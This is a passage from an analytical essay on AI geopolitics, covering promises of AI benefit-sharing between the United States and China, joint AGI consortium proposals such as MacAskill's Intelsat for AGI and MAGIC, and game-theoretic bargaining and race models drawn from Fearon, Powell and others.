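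Escrow therefore still binds such a leader if the deposit is large enough and the host can act quickly, but both conditions are hard to guarantee in advance.

More speculative devices would enforce the leader's promises automatically. Patell and Guest describe weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and mechanisms that would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. These could in principle restrain even a dominant state. But each side would have reason to look for ways to fool the sensors, and the leader might build new AI systems or weapons without the restrictions. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

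Patell and Guest do not claim that promises and inspections would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They argue that reassurance is still worth trying because real governments are much less certain. Suppose China's leaders see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would use it to destroy them. The combined risk is 12.5%. If promises and inspections halve the last probability, the risk falls to about 6%. If the leaders were certain of the first two points, the same measures would still leave a 25% risk. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and it may have to last only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest also criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust one another, without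 considering whether a leader could deliberately build trust.

Promises of money have a further advantage because growth makes payments, like penalties, look trivial. If a country's economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the country produces today. A leading country with that much growth could keep a generous promise at little cost, unless it feared what its rival would do with the money.

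### Objections to sharing

Ordinary trade might spread the benefits of AI without any promise. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded publicly available models such as Meta's Llama 2, and that the price of using leading models has fallen. This is a good objection to some aid schemes, but a much weaker one to promises made to rivals. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were officially unavailable in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Even where trade reaches a rival, the leader's government can usually stop it, so trade gives the rival little assurance about the future.

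Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities. More people might be able to use AI to develop biological weapons, and more developers at the frontier might mean more pressure to skip safety tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving supervised access instead of model weights, and checking that customers don't use shared computing power to train dangerous models. These precautions seem sensible, but a rival may reject them because each gives the leader more control over what the recipient can do.

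Recipients may also become dependent. A country that has reorganised its public services around foreign AI could be worse off after losing access than if it had never had it, and the leader could extract concessions by threatening to cut it off. Dennis and colleagues reply that recipients should help design the arrangements, and that commitments need mechanisms to hold the leader accountable. A rival would still need a reason to believe that those mechanisms would work. Dependence is also hard to separate from the stake that was supposed to discourage an attack, because a country with a lot to lose if the leader's data centres are destroyed has just as much to lose if the leader withdraws access. Mutual dependence would be less threatening, but the leader would then have to rely on its rival for something important.

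### What rivals have actually offered

Much of the benefit-sharing that governments have announced is for third countries. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators presented the partnerships as a reason for Washington to fear losing ground. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes such sharing as a form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid. It may help the recipients, but it gives the other superpower no reason to feel safer.

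The United States and China have offered each other much less. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for handling incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but neither description includes a promise to share those benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. According to China's account, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US,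 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

These steps may still be useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Regular talks could also give the two governments a place to negotiate a more substantial offer.

The most obvious benefits for Washington to offer are things it already restricts. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists Chinese access to American models, and the relationship between the talks and chip export controls, among the issues still to be addressed. Easing these restrictions would give China something concrete, and sooner than a share of AGI's future profits. Washington could also easily reverse the change, and American officials would have to accept that it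 might help China catch up. Beijing might not see it as generosity, since China would be getting back what it could have bought without the controls.

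## A joint AGI project that pays states to give up their own

Easing export controls would still leave the United States and China with rival AI programmes. A more ambitious bargain would replace most national programmes with one that several states own together. States that stopped pursuing AGI on their own would get a share of what the joint project earned. Such a consortium is a contract, so it can be examined by what each party gives up, what it gets in return, and who decides whether it has kept its word.

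### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed version is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and expects many specifics to be wrong, but they are still worth examining because most proposals on this scale don't have any.

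The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely. China isn't a founder either, because MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members.

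Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. To train a larger model, a member would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but a project with no close competitor would have time to stop for a few months in the middle of an intelligence recursion if something looked wrong.

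| Holder | Equity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Decides ordinary questions alone; has access to off-switches and holds part of the model weights |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Have access to off-switches and hold the other parts of the weights |
| All countries in good standing | 10% together | No seat on the board unless they also invest |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23%, on sale in stages | Votes for countries only |

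Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary of the plan adds that two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must agree, but the draft treaty leaves this out. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the count ignored their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then pass major decisions alone.

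MacAskill would restrain Washington with physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be on other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to off-switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Cryptographers can already split a key into nine pieces so that any six can rebuild it and five reveal nothing. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because the project has to decrypt a model to use it, and whoever controls the machines at that moment might be able to copy it.

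A country outside the project is "in good standing" if it doesn't train frontier models and refrains from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. It gets cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the 10% pool. Countries that refuse these conditions lose all AI-related trade. The plan would offer China these benefits in return for giving up both its own attempt at AGI and the option of sabotaging the American one.

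### What China would get

Half of the 10% pool goes to countries in equal shares, and half in proportion to population. If all of the world's roughly 195 countries are in good standing, each gets about 0.026% of the project from the equal half. China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, so it also gets about 17% of the other half, or 0.85% of the project, for a total of a little under 0.9%. If the nine founders took nothing from the pool, because they already have shares, China's part would rise to just under 1%. If India also forfeited its part by refusing to stop, China would get about 1.2%.

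This formula is not based on what a country gives up. India would receive slightly more than China, although China would abandon a far larger AI programme.

Even a 1% share of the project's profit could be worth a great deal. If the project one day made an annual profit equal to today's world output, roughly $115 trillion, China's 0.9% would be worth about $1 trillion a year, or around a twentieth of its present economy. America's 52% would be worth about $60 trillion a year, twice its present economy. China would be richer than before but much weaker relative to the United States. For a government whose main fear is domination, that could be worse than a world in which neither country had AGI.

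The other benefits may be worth more to China than the equity. Access to AI that can do nearly any job could transform its economy, even if the profits went elsewhere. The promise to respect China's sovereignty directly addresses the fear of domination, but it has all the weaknesses of the promises that Patell and Guest examine.

China could also buy in. If it bought the entire 23%, it would hold about 24% of the project, more than the eight smaller founders combined. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so 23% would cost China about $230 billion. It would get a seat on the board, a large share of the profits, and the right to buy the best chips.

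China would not get a veto. The United States and the other founders hold 67% of the equity, just over two thirds. Even if China bought every share on sale, and every country in the pool could vote and sided with it, they would have only 33%. They could not block anything unless at least one founder sided with them. China would also have no off-switch and no part of the model weights, since those belong to founders.

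If China didn't buy in, it might lose some of the access to chips it has now, even if it stopped training frontier models and stayed in good standing. Under the draft treaty, only members have the right to buy frontier chips, meaning Nvidia's H100 or better. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States has already allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions.

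The founders would also control the terms of the deal after China had accepted it. They could vote that China was no longer in good standing, or reject it if it applied to join. The project can also change the training threshold, and would have reason to lower it as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous. China could then have to give up more each year for the same 1%. These powers would give China reason to be reluctant to accept the deal.

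A fair defence of the plan is that China may be worse off refusing it. If the United States is going to build AGI anyway, China can choose between a small share and nothing. This is a reasonable argument for accepting the money, but a weaker one for closing the programme that protects China if the Americans break their word. The argument is strongest if Chinese leaders are already sure they will lose the race, but in that case they may also be most tempted to attack.

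China might accept less in exchange for restraint if its leaders don't want to race anyway. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies. But even a government uninterested in superintelligence may want its companies to sell good AI models, which the training limit would also restrict. They also worry that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is. An American-led project with training runs ten times larger than before would be strong evidence that the United States is racing.

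The penalty for refusing, a complete loss of AI-related trade, would be far more painful than the loss of a 1% share, provided that the founders actually imposed it. Present policy gives some reason to doubt that they would. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Pax Silica, a coalition on chip supply that the United States already leads. Canada was not in it, and Germany appeared to have only guest status through the European Union, although both are on MacAskill's list of founders. CEPA also notes that Washington was asking its partners to coordinate their export controls while it sold H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee.

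For these reasons, the 10% pool would probably not persuade China to give up its own AGI project. It might work quite well on countries with no serious prospect of building AGI, since they would be paid for giving up very little, but their restraint also matters least.

### How the first Intelsat treated the Soviet Union

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history behind the proposal. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days later, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global network of communications satellites, a field the Americans led. The network would bring quick prestige and carry American culture to developing countries before they could turn communist.

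The United States could have built the network alone, and the telephone company AT&T wanted to. But AT&T planned to use satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served the profitable routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide system with foreign partners. Within a month the US government had decided to keep the negotiations away from the United Nations, because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country.

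It negotiated instead with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they reached an interim agreement in 1964, two years after the law. Votes depended on use of the network, estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

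Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. America's partners had accepted an unequal bargain partly because it was temporary. They expected, correctly, that the American lead would shrink and let them negotiate better terms later. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT after a transition. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

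The Soviet Union stayed out, even though the principles of the interim agreement committed Intelsat to a single system open to all states. The Soviets were behind in communications satellites, and most of their long-distance traffic was domestic, so they had little use for an international network. In 1971 they launched their own network, Intersputnik, which remained tiny by comparison.

Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept a minority share in an American-led project and can agree to one quickly, but much weaker evidence that a rival will. Intelsat never asked the Soviet Union to give anything up, and it didn't need to, because a second satellite network threatened nobody. The joint AGI project, however, is supposed to prevent a second one. China also has far more use for AGI than the Soviet Union had for international telephone calls, and a much better chance of building its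 own.

MacAskill copies the interim agreement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. Another important difference is that in 1964 everyone expected the leader's advantage to fade before the second negotiation. If AGI makes the United States steadily stronger, the promise to renegotiate is worth much less, because the other parties will have less to bargain with by then. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be unwilling to give up influence later if its dominance is growing.

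Some of the differences would help a joint AGI project. American AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, while American satellites needed little foreign technology, so US allies would have more to bargain with this time. The benefits could also be so large that even a small fraction would be worth having. Both points make it easier to imagine the allies signing than China signing.

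### Other bargains of the same kind

A state can be paid for restraint without a joint project. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits of AI widely, and use their control of chips to keep others from undercutting the rules. These countries contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. The shared benefits, which might include cheap access to models, reserved computing power, or cash, would compensate members for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe warns that benefits generous enough to attract members could also let a country leave the agreement with computing power and model weights.

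Chips for Peace would require less of China than MacAskill's plan, since members keep their own AI industries. But its benefits are meant mainly for the Global South, and its strongest threat, expulsion, is weakening as China builds its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the threat will no longer deter it. O'Keefe thinks the alliance would then be seriously weakened unless it admitted China. By that point, however, China could manage without the terms the alliance offered.

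Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a stricter monopoly with a wider membership in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban large training runs everywhere else. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a thousand times lower than the one in MacAskill's draft. The United States and China might sponsor MAGIC jointly, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both. Every other country could join.

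MAGIC would first reward its members with scientific discoveries. It would begin with narrow AI for tasks such as developing medicines, and move to more general systems only once it had shown them to be safe. Discoveries make a good reward because giving a cure to one more country costs almost nothing and doesn't leave less for the others. Sharing them would also shift the balance of power less than sharing model weights. But members that had given up their own programmes might wait decades for the general systems, which would bring the largest economic gains, or never get them, because MAGIC would stop work on any design it couldn't prove safe.

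Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which keeps control of its research partly because all the equipment is in one place. The comparison is more useful for deciding how to run a laboratory than for persuading states to join one. CERN's members pooled their money to build machines they could hardly have afforded alone, and none had to close a national programme out of fear of what it might discover. The United States and China, by contrast, can each afford an AGI project. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether a global ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, so their plan describes the joint institution but not how states would come to agree to it. Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an international AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles as plans for one over atomic energy, such as the Baruch Plan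 of 1946.

A multi-sovereign design from 2026 is meant to combine a consortium with MAIM. An international organisation would bring most of the world's frontier computing power into a few closely monitored sites and develop safe AI there. As the danger passed, members could again use a growing share of the computing power, under quotas that could reflect population and need. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off any project they thought dangerous. In an extreme case, a single state could attack the data centres, which the organisation would place far from cities for that reason.

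This is a much better deal for China than 1% of an American company, because China would have a say in shutting the project down and some means of acting alone if others captured the organisation. The drawback is that any sizeable faction could stop AI development for everyone. Washington would also have to give China the means to switch off American AI, which MacAskill's plan is designed to avoid.

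At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that nobody build the technology. The United States and China would lead negotiations for a ban on training above a strict limit, with close monitoring of chips. Without a joint project, states would not argue over who controls one. They would also have much less to share, so fear of superintelligence would have to provide most of the motivation that payments provide in the other plans.

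### Is a consortium another bid for monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a CERN-style consortium and an American Manhattan Project for AI as two varieties of a "monopoly" strategy, in which a single project tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else. If this is right, a consortium would provoke the same sabotage as a national project. But their detailed argument is about the American project, and they say much less about why a rival would feel just as threatened by a project that it partly controlled.

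Supporters of a consortium can reply that shared control removes the threat, because a state that can stop the project has less to fear from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a US-led project with allies, makes a weaker version of this reply, suggesting that an adversary would find it harder to portray a joint project as one country's illegitimate grab for power. That may help with public opinion in neutral countries, but the involvement of allies such as Canada and New Zealand is unlikely to do much to reassure a Chinese government that expects to be dominated.

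The reply succeeds only for the states that share control. Intelsat for AGI gives America's allies real protection against Washington through off-switches, votes and data centres on their own soil. China would have none of these unless it bought votes, and even then it would always be in the minority. From China's position, nine hostile or wary countries would be pooling their resources in a project that explicitly aims to stay decisively ahead of everyone else. The charge of monopoly is fair, and MacAskill largely accepts the description, wanting at least a temporary monopoly because it would leave time for caution. MacAskill also concedes that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

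MacAskill accepts that risk because of the danger of dictatorship. A coalition of democracies seems less likely to end in tyranny than one country acting alone, because each member fears being dominated by the others and will demand checks. On this view, giving authoritarian governments a large say would make the resulting world worse even if it made war less likely. Someone who thinks a preventive war or a reckless race is the greater danger should want China inside the project, with its own off-switch.

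The charge is much weaker against a project that China helps to run, such as MAGIC with two sponsors or the multi-sovereign design. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend joint off-switches and could accept an intelligence recursion that several states supervised, with negotiated sharing of the benefits, which comes close to a consortium. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who controls the off-switches and whether states would agree to share them before anyone had made a threat. MacAskill also expects that threats might be necessary, and lists withholding chipmaking equipment, cyberattacks, and strikes on data centres among the ways other countries could push the United States into a joint project.

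Even a joint project between the United States and China would leave out other states. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy either country, and it might see their joint monopoly as the worst outcome. Forethought suggests that a consortium may need to share benefits with nuclear-armed states outside it, so that its members don't become overwhelmingly dominant. If so, a consortium of the United States and China would face the same problem with Russia that Intelsat for AGI leaves unsolved with China.

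## What bargaining models say about promises and threats

Every arrangement described so far tries to divide something valuable between states when one of them may soon become much stronger than the others. Political scientists usually study such problems with bargaining models, which treat war as a failure to agree on terms. The models are very simple, but they can show how large a promised share must be and how confident a rival must be of getting it.

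### Why a deal should exist

War is expensive, so two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever division fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they so often don't. Suppose two players can split $100 peacefully, or can each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and A and B would lose fractions a and b of the value at stake by fighting. Both then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. A more destructive war widens this range.

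Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fight. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. If both players are certain they would win the $100, each expects $80 from a fight, so no split can satisfy both. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that understand each other perfectly.

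### A worked example

Suppose a leader is close to building AGI, and a follower has to decide whether to sabotage the project. To use invented numbers, say the future is worth 100 in total. If the sabotage works, the two countries are equals again and get 50 each. If it fails, the leader gets all 100. Each side also loses 12 from the conflict, whether or not the sabotage works.

| | Sabotage works 60% of the time | Sabotage works 90% of the time |
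|---|---|---|
| Value of conflict to the follower | 0.6 × 50 − 12 = 18 | 0.9 × 50 − 12 = 33 |
| Value of conflict to the leader | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 − 12 = 58 | 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 − 12 = 43 |
| Follower's shares that both prefer to conflict | 18 to 42 | 33 to 57 |
| How likely a promise of 30 must seem | 60% | Too small even if certain |

If sabotage works 60% of the time, an attack is worth 18 to the follower. The leader could offer 30, which is also worth 18 if the follower thinks there is a 60% chance of being paid and expects nothing otherwise. If the follower is more confident than that, it should wait. If sabotage works 90% of the time, an attack is worth 33, so the leader has to offer more than 30.

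The range of acceptable deals is 24 wide in both columns because the conflict would waste 24. Better sabotage doesn't make a deal harder to find, but it means the leader has to promise more. Greater losses from fighting would reduce that promise. If each side lost 30 instead of 12, the 60% attack would be worth nothing to the follower, and the leader would not have to promise anything. This is one way to express the doubt Rendall and colleagues have about two nuclear powers going to war over software.

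The leader could also stop, which would leave both countries with 50. If sabotage works 60% of the time, the leader does better to carry on and risk the attack, which is worth 58. At 90%, carrying on is worth only 43, so the leader should stop if it believes that the follower won't attack anyway. Below 76%, the threat alone doesn't restrain the leader, and only a deal prevents a fight. Above 76%, the threat can work alone, and the leader has no reason to give away more than 50.

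The example treats domination as getting nothing, but a government might think it far worse. If sabotage has a 60% chance of working and domination counts as zero, a promise of 40 has to seem only 45% likely to be kept. If domination counts as −100, the figure rises to 56%. The worse domination seems, the closer the required probability gets to the 60% chance that sabotage would work. A badly frightened government would therefore want a promise about as reliable as its sabotage, and making the promise more generous would help very little.

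### Why the leader might not pay

The analysis so far takes the follower's confidence in the promise as given, but that confidence depends on the leader's incentive to keep it. Once the leader has AGI, it keeps 70 if it gives the follower the promised 30, and 100 minus any penalty if it breaks the promise. A purely self-interested leader therefore keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least 30. If the largest penalty anyone could impose is 10, the most this leader can credibly promise is 10. The follower needs 18, so it attacks, even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

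*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general test, under which a deal fails if the coming shift in power is larger than the amount peace would save. In the example, the leader can secure 58 by fighting now, or 100 by waiting until it has a decisive advantage. That shift of 42 is larger than the 24 that peace would save.

The deal would survive if the leader could secure no more than 82 after building AGI, since the follower could then be sure of its 18 whatever the leader wanted. This is the theoretical case for sharing power as well as benefits, for example by giving the follower an off-switch or a copy of the model weights. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, when one state gained territory, the other powers expected it to let them gain some too.

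A leader can also pay in advance. Powell's test allows for this, but a state can hand over only what it already has. If everything the leader owns today is worth 5 on the scale of the example, it cannot pay 18 in advance. Advance payment is therefore less effective when a technology will make the future enormously richer than the present.

This can happen even if the leader isn't malicious and the follower isn't paranoid. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. One of his examples is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Germany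 much more willing to risk one.

States also find it harder to bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the stronger position to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. China would likely have the same worry if it were asked to close its frontier AI programme.

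Small concessions may be safer than large ones. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one state keeps demanding territory and the other keeps giving way, and they never fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's own version, war is certain only if a single concession causes a fairly large shift. This gives some support to phased agreements, but much less if the last step before an intelligence recursion decides the outcome.

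*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. One remedy it suggests is an AI that is unwilling to help its government overpower other nations. Such an AI could restrain the leading country, but the trailing country would have to confirm how the AI had been trained and that nobody could retrain it.

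There is some room for trust, because a government's temperament may restrain it. Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's and Powell's games to include this possibility. The leader first signals its intentions, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Since the rival doesn't know what kind of government it is dealing with, its 60% confidence could combine an estimate of the penalty for cheating with a guess about the leader's character.

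### What an attack would settle

The commitment problem affects sabotage too. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the theory for not explaining how fighting solves the problem, unless it destroys one side completely. If the two states couldn't trust each other before the war, it isn't clear why they could afterward.

In the example, one successful attack makes the two countries permanently equal, but a real leader could rebuild its data centres and try again. Suppose the follower needed a second successful attack, with the same odds and the same cost, to get its 50. The chance of succeeding twice is 36%, so the expected value of the prize is 18. The expected cost is 12 for the first attack and 7.2 for the second, which happens only if the first works. The campaign is then worth −1.2, and the follower would do better not to start. Sabotage that only delays a project is therefore a much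 weaker threat than its success rate suggests, and a follower that knows this should accept a smaller promise.

A permanent standoff is expensive to maintain, and Powell shows that a state may prefer one war to paying forever for the forces that deter its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable threatening AI projects whenever they appear, which would require years of spying and constant readiness to attack. If that became too expensive, a government might be tempted to end the contest with one large strike.

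### Whether the prize can be divided

All the calculations assume that the states can divide the 100 in any proportion. They can divide money this way, but they may not be able to divide security, because nobody can own 30% of a decisive strategic advantage.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among their families. Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize is only another commitment problem. Both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as a war and skip the fighting.

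The United States and China could in theory toss a coin to decide who builds AGI, but the loser would then have the same reason to attack as before the toss. Although Powell's argument is correct, it helps little here because the states would still have to trust each other to accept the result.

The models also assume that governments don't enjoy large gambles and that each acts as a single rational person. Experiments are needed to test whether real people keep promises that leave them worse off, or attack when the calculations favor it.

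### When haste is the danger

In the worked example, AGI does whatever its owner wants. Another family of models drops this assumption and describes how much safety competitors will give up to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each with some ability to build AI. A team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

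A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams, ability varies between 0 and μ, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, then each team chooses a safety level of μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.5.

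Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging projects. Sharing the benefits would also reduce it. If the winner keeps two thirds of the benefits and gives the loser one third, losing is worth half as much as winning, which is equivalent to an enmity of e = 0.5. In this case, promising the loser a third could remove the danger entirely, but only because nobody knows how able the teams are. If everyone knows every team's ability, the same promise reduces the risk from 67% to 42%.

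The paper's most surprising result is that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability. This is a difficulty for proposals that rely on inspections. The model deals with knowledge of how capable a rival is, while inspectors would mainly want to know whether the rival is keeping an agreement, but someone who inspects a data centre would probably learn both.

The model assumes that any share that lowers e will be delivered, so it has no commitment problem. It also leaves out sabotage. It shows that a promise would make a race safer if others believed it, but it doesn't explain why they would.

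*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further, finding that in its model an equal split of the prize completely removes the range of conditions under which competitors rush to deploy AGI against their own interests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this is too optimistic. In its model, competing AI companies go too fast for two separate reasons. Speed improves a company's chance of winning the prize, and each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. A prize that doesn't depend on speed removes only the first motive. With two identical competitors, each would still ignore half of the danger. Governments may differ from companies, but they too would bear only part of the harm from a global disaster.

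### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when AGI development has this structure. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

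Accelerating against a slower rival improves a country's chances by 0.5 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to go slowly if the other does. But if one accelerates, the other does too, because it incurs c either way.

The RAND report doesn't discuss a promise to share, but its model can easily include one. Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 20, so a country that puts the cost at 10 accelerates whatever its rival does. If the winner will hand over 30, A becomes 70, B becomes 30 and the gain falls to 8, which is less than the cost, so restraint becomes possible. Sharing also reduces the trust that restraint requires. If the cost is 40, a country without the promise should go slowly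 only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too. With the promise, 20% is enough.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. If one country accelerates, its rival can punish it by accelerating in later rounds. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems far away, provided that steady development brings reasonably good benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain for punishment, so countries are more tempted to accelerate.

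The model has many limits, which its authors list. Both countries have the same information and the same payoffs, exactly one of them is certain to build AGI, and neither can gain by letting the other go first and copying it. The cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Neither country can attack the other's project, so the model can't be used to compare promises with sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) relaxes the symmetry by modelling a frontrunner and a laggard. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

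In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the belief, held by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project. Loss of control also becomes more likely, because AI could gain such a lead only by improving very fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system might let the few people in charge of it overthrow democracy at home. A state would have to survive all three dangers to win the race.

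Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Verification could then be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

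Katzke and Futerman also think that verification is more feasible for superintelligence than for most AI. Monitoring an arms agreement is difficult when it reveals other military secrets, and ordinary AI will be mixed into everything an army does. A state could keep a superintelligence project apart from its military systems, in data centres too large to hide. They concede that verification might become less feasible if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

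The argument works well against someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive and hasn't thought about how dangerous that makes it. But the conclusion depends heavily on the lone winner's payoff being 2. If it were 11, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman describe such a case themselves. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they should build it. Restraint would make sense only if an agreement brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

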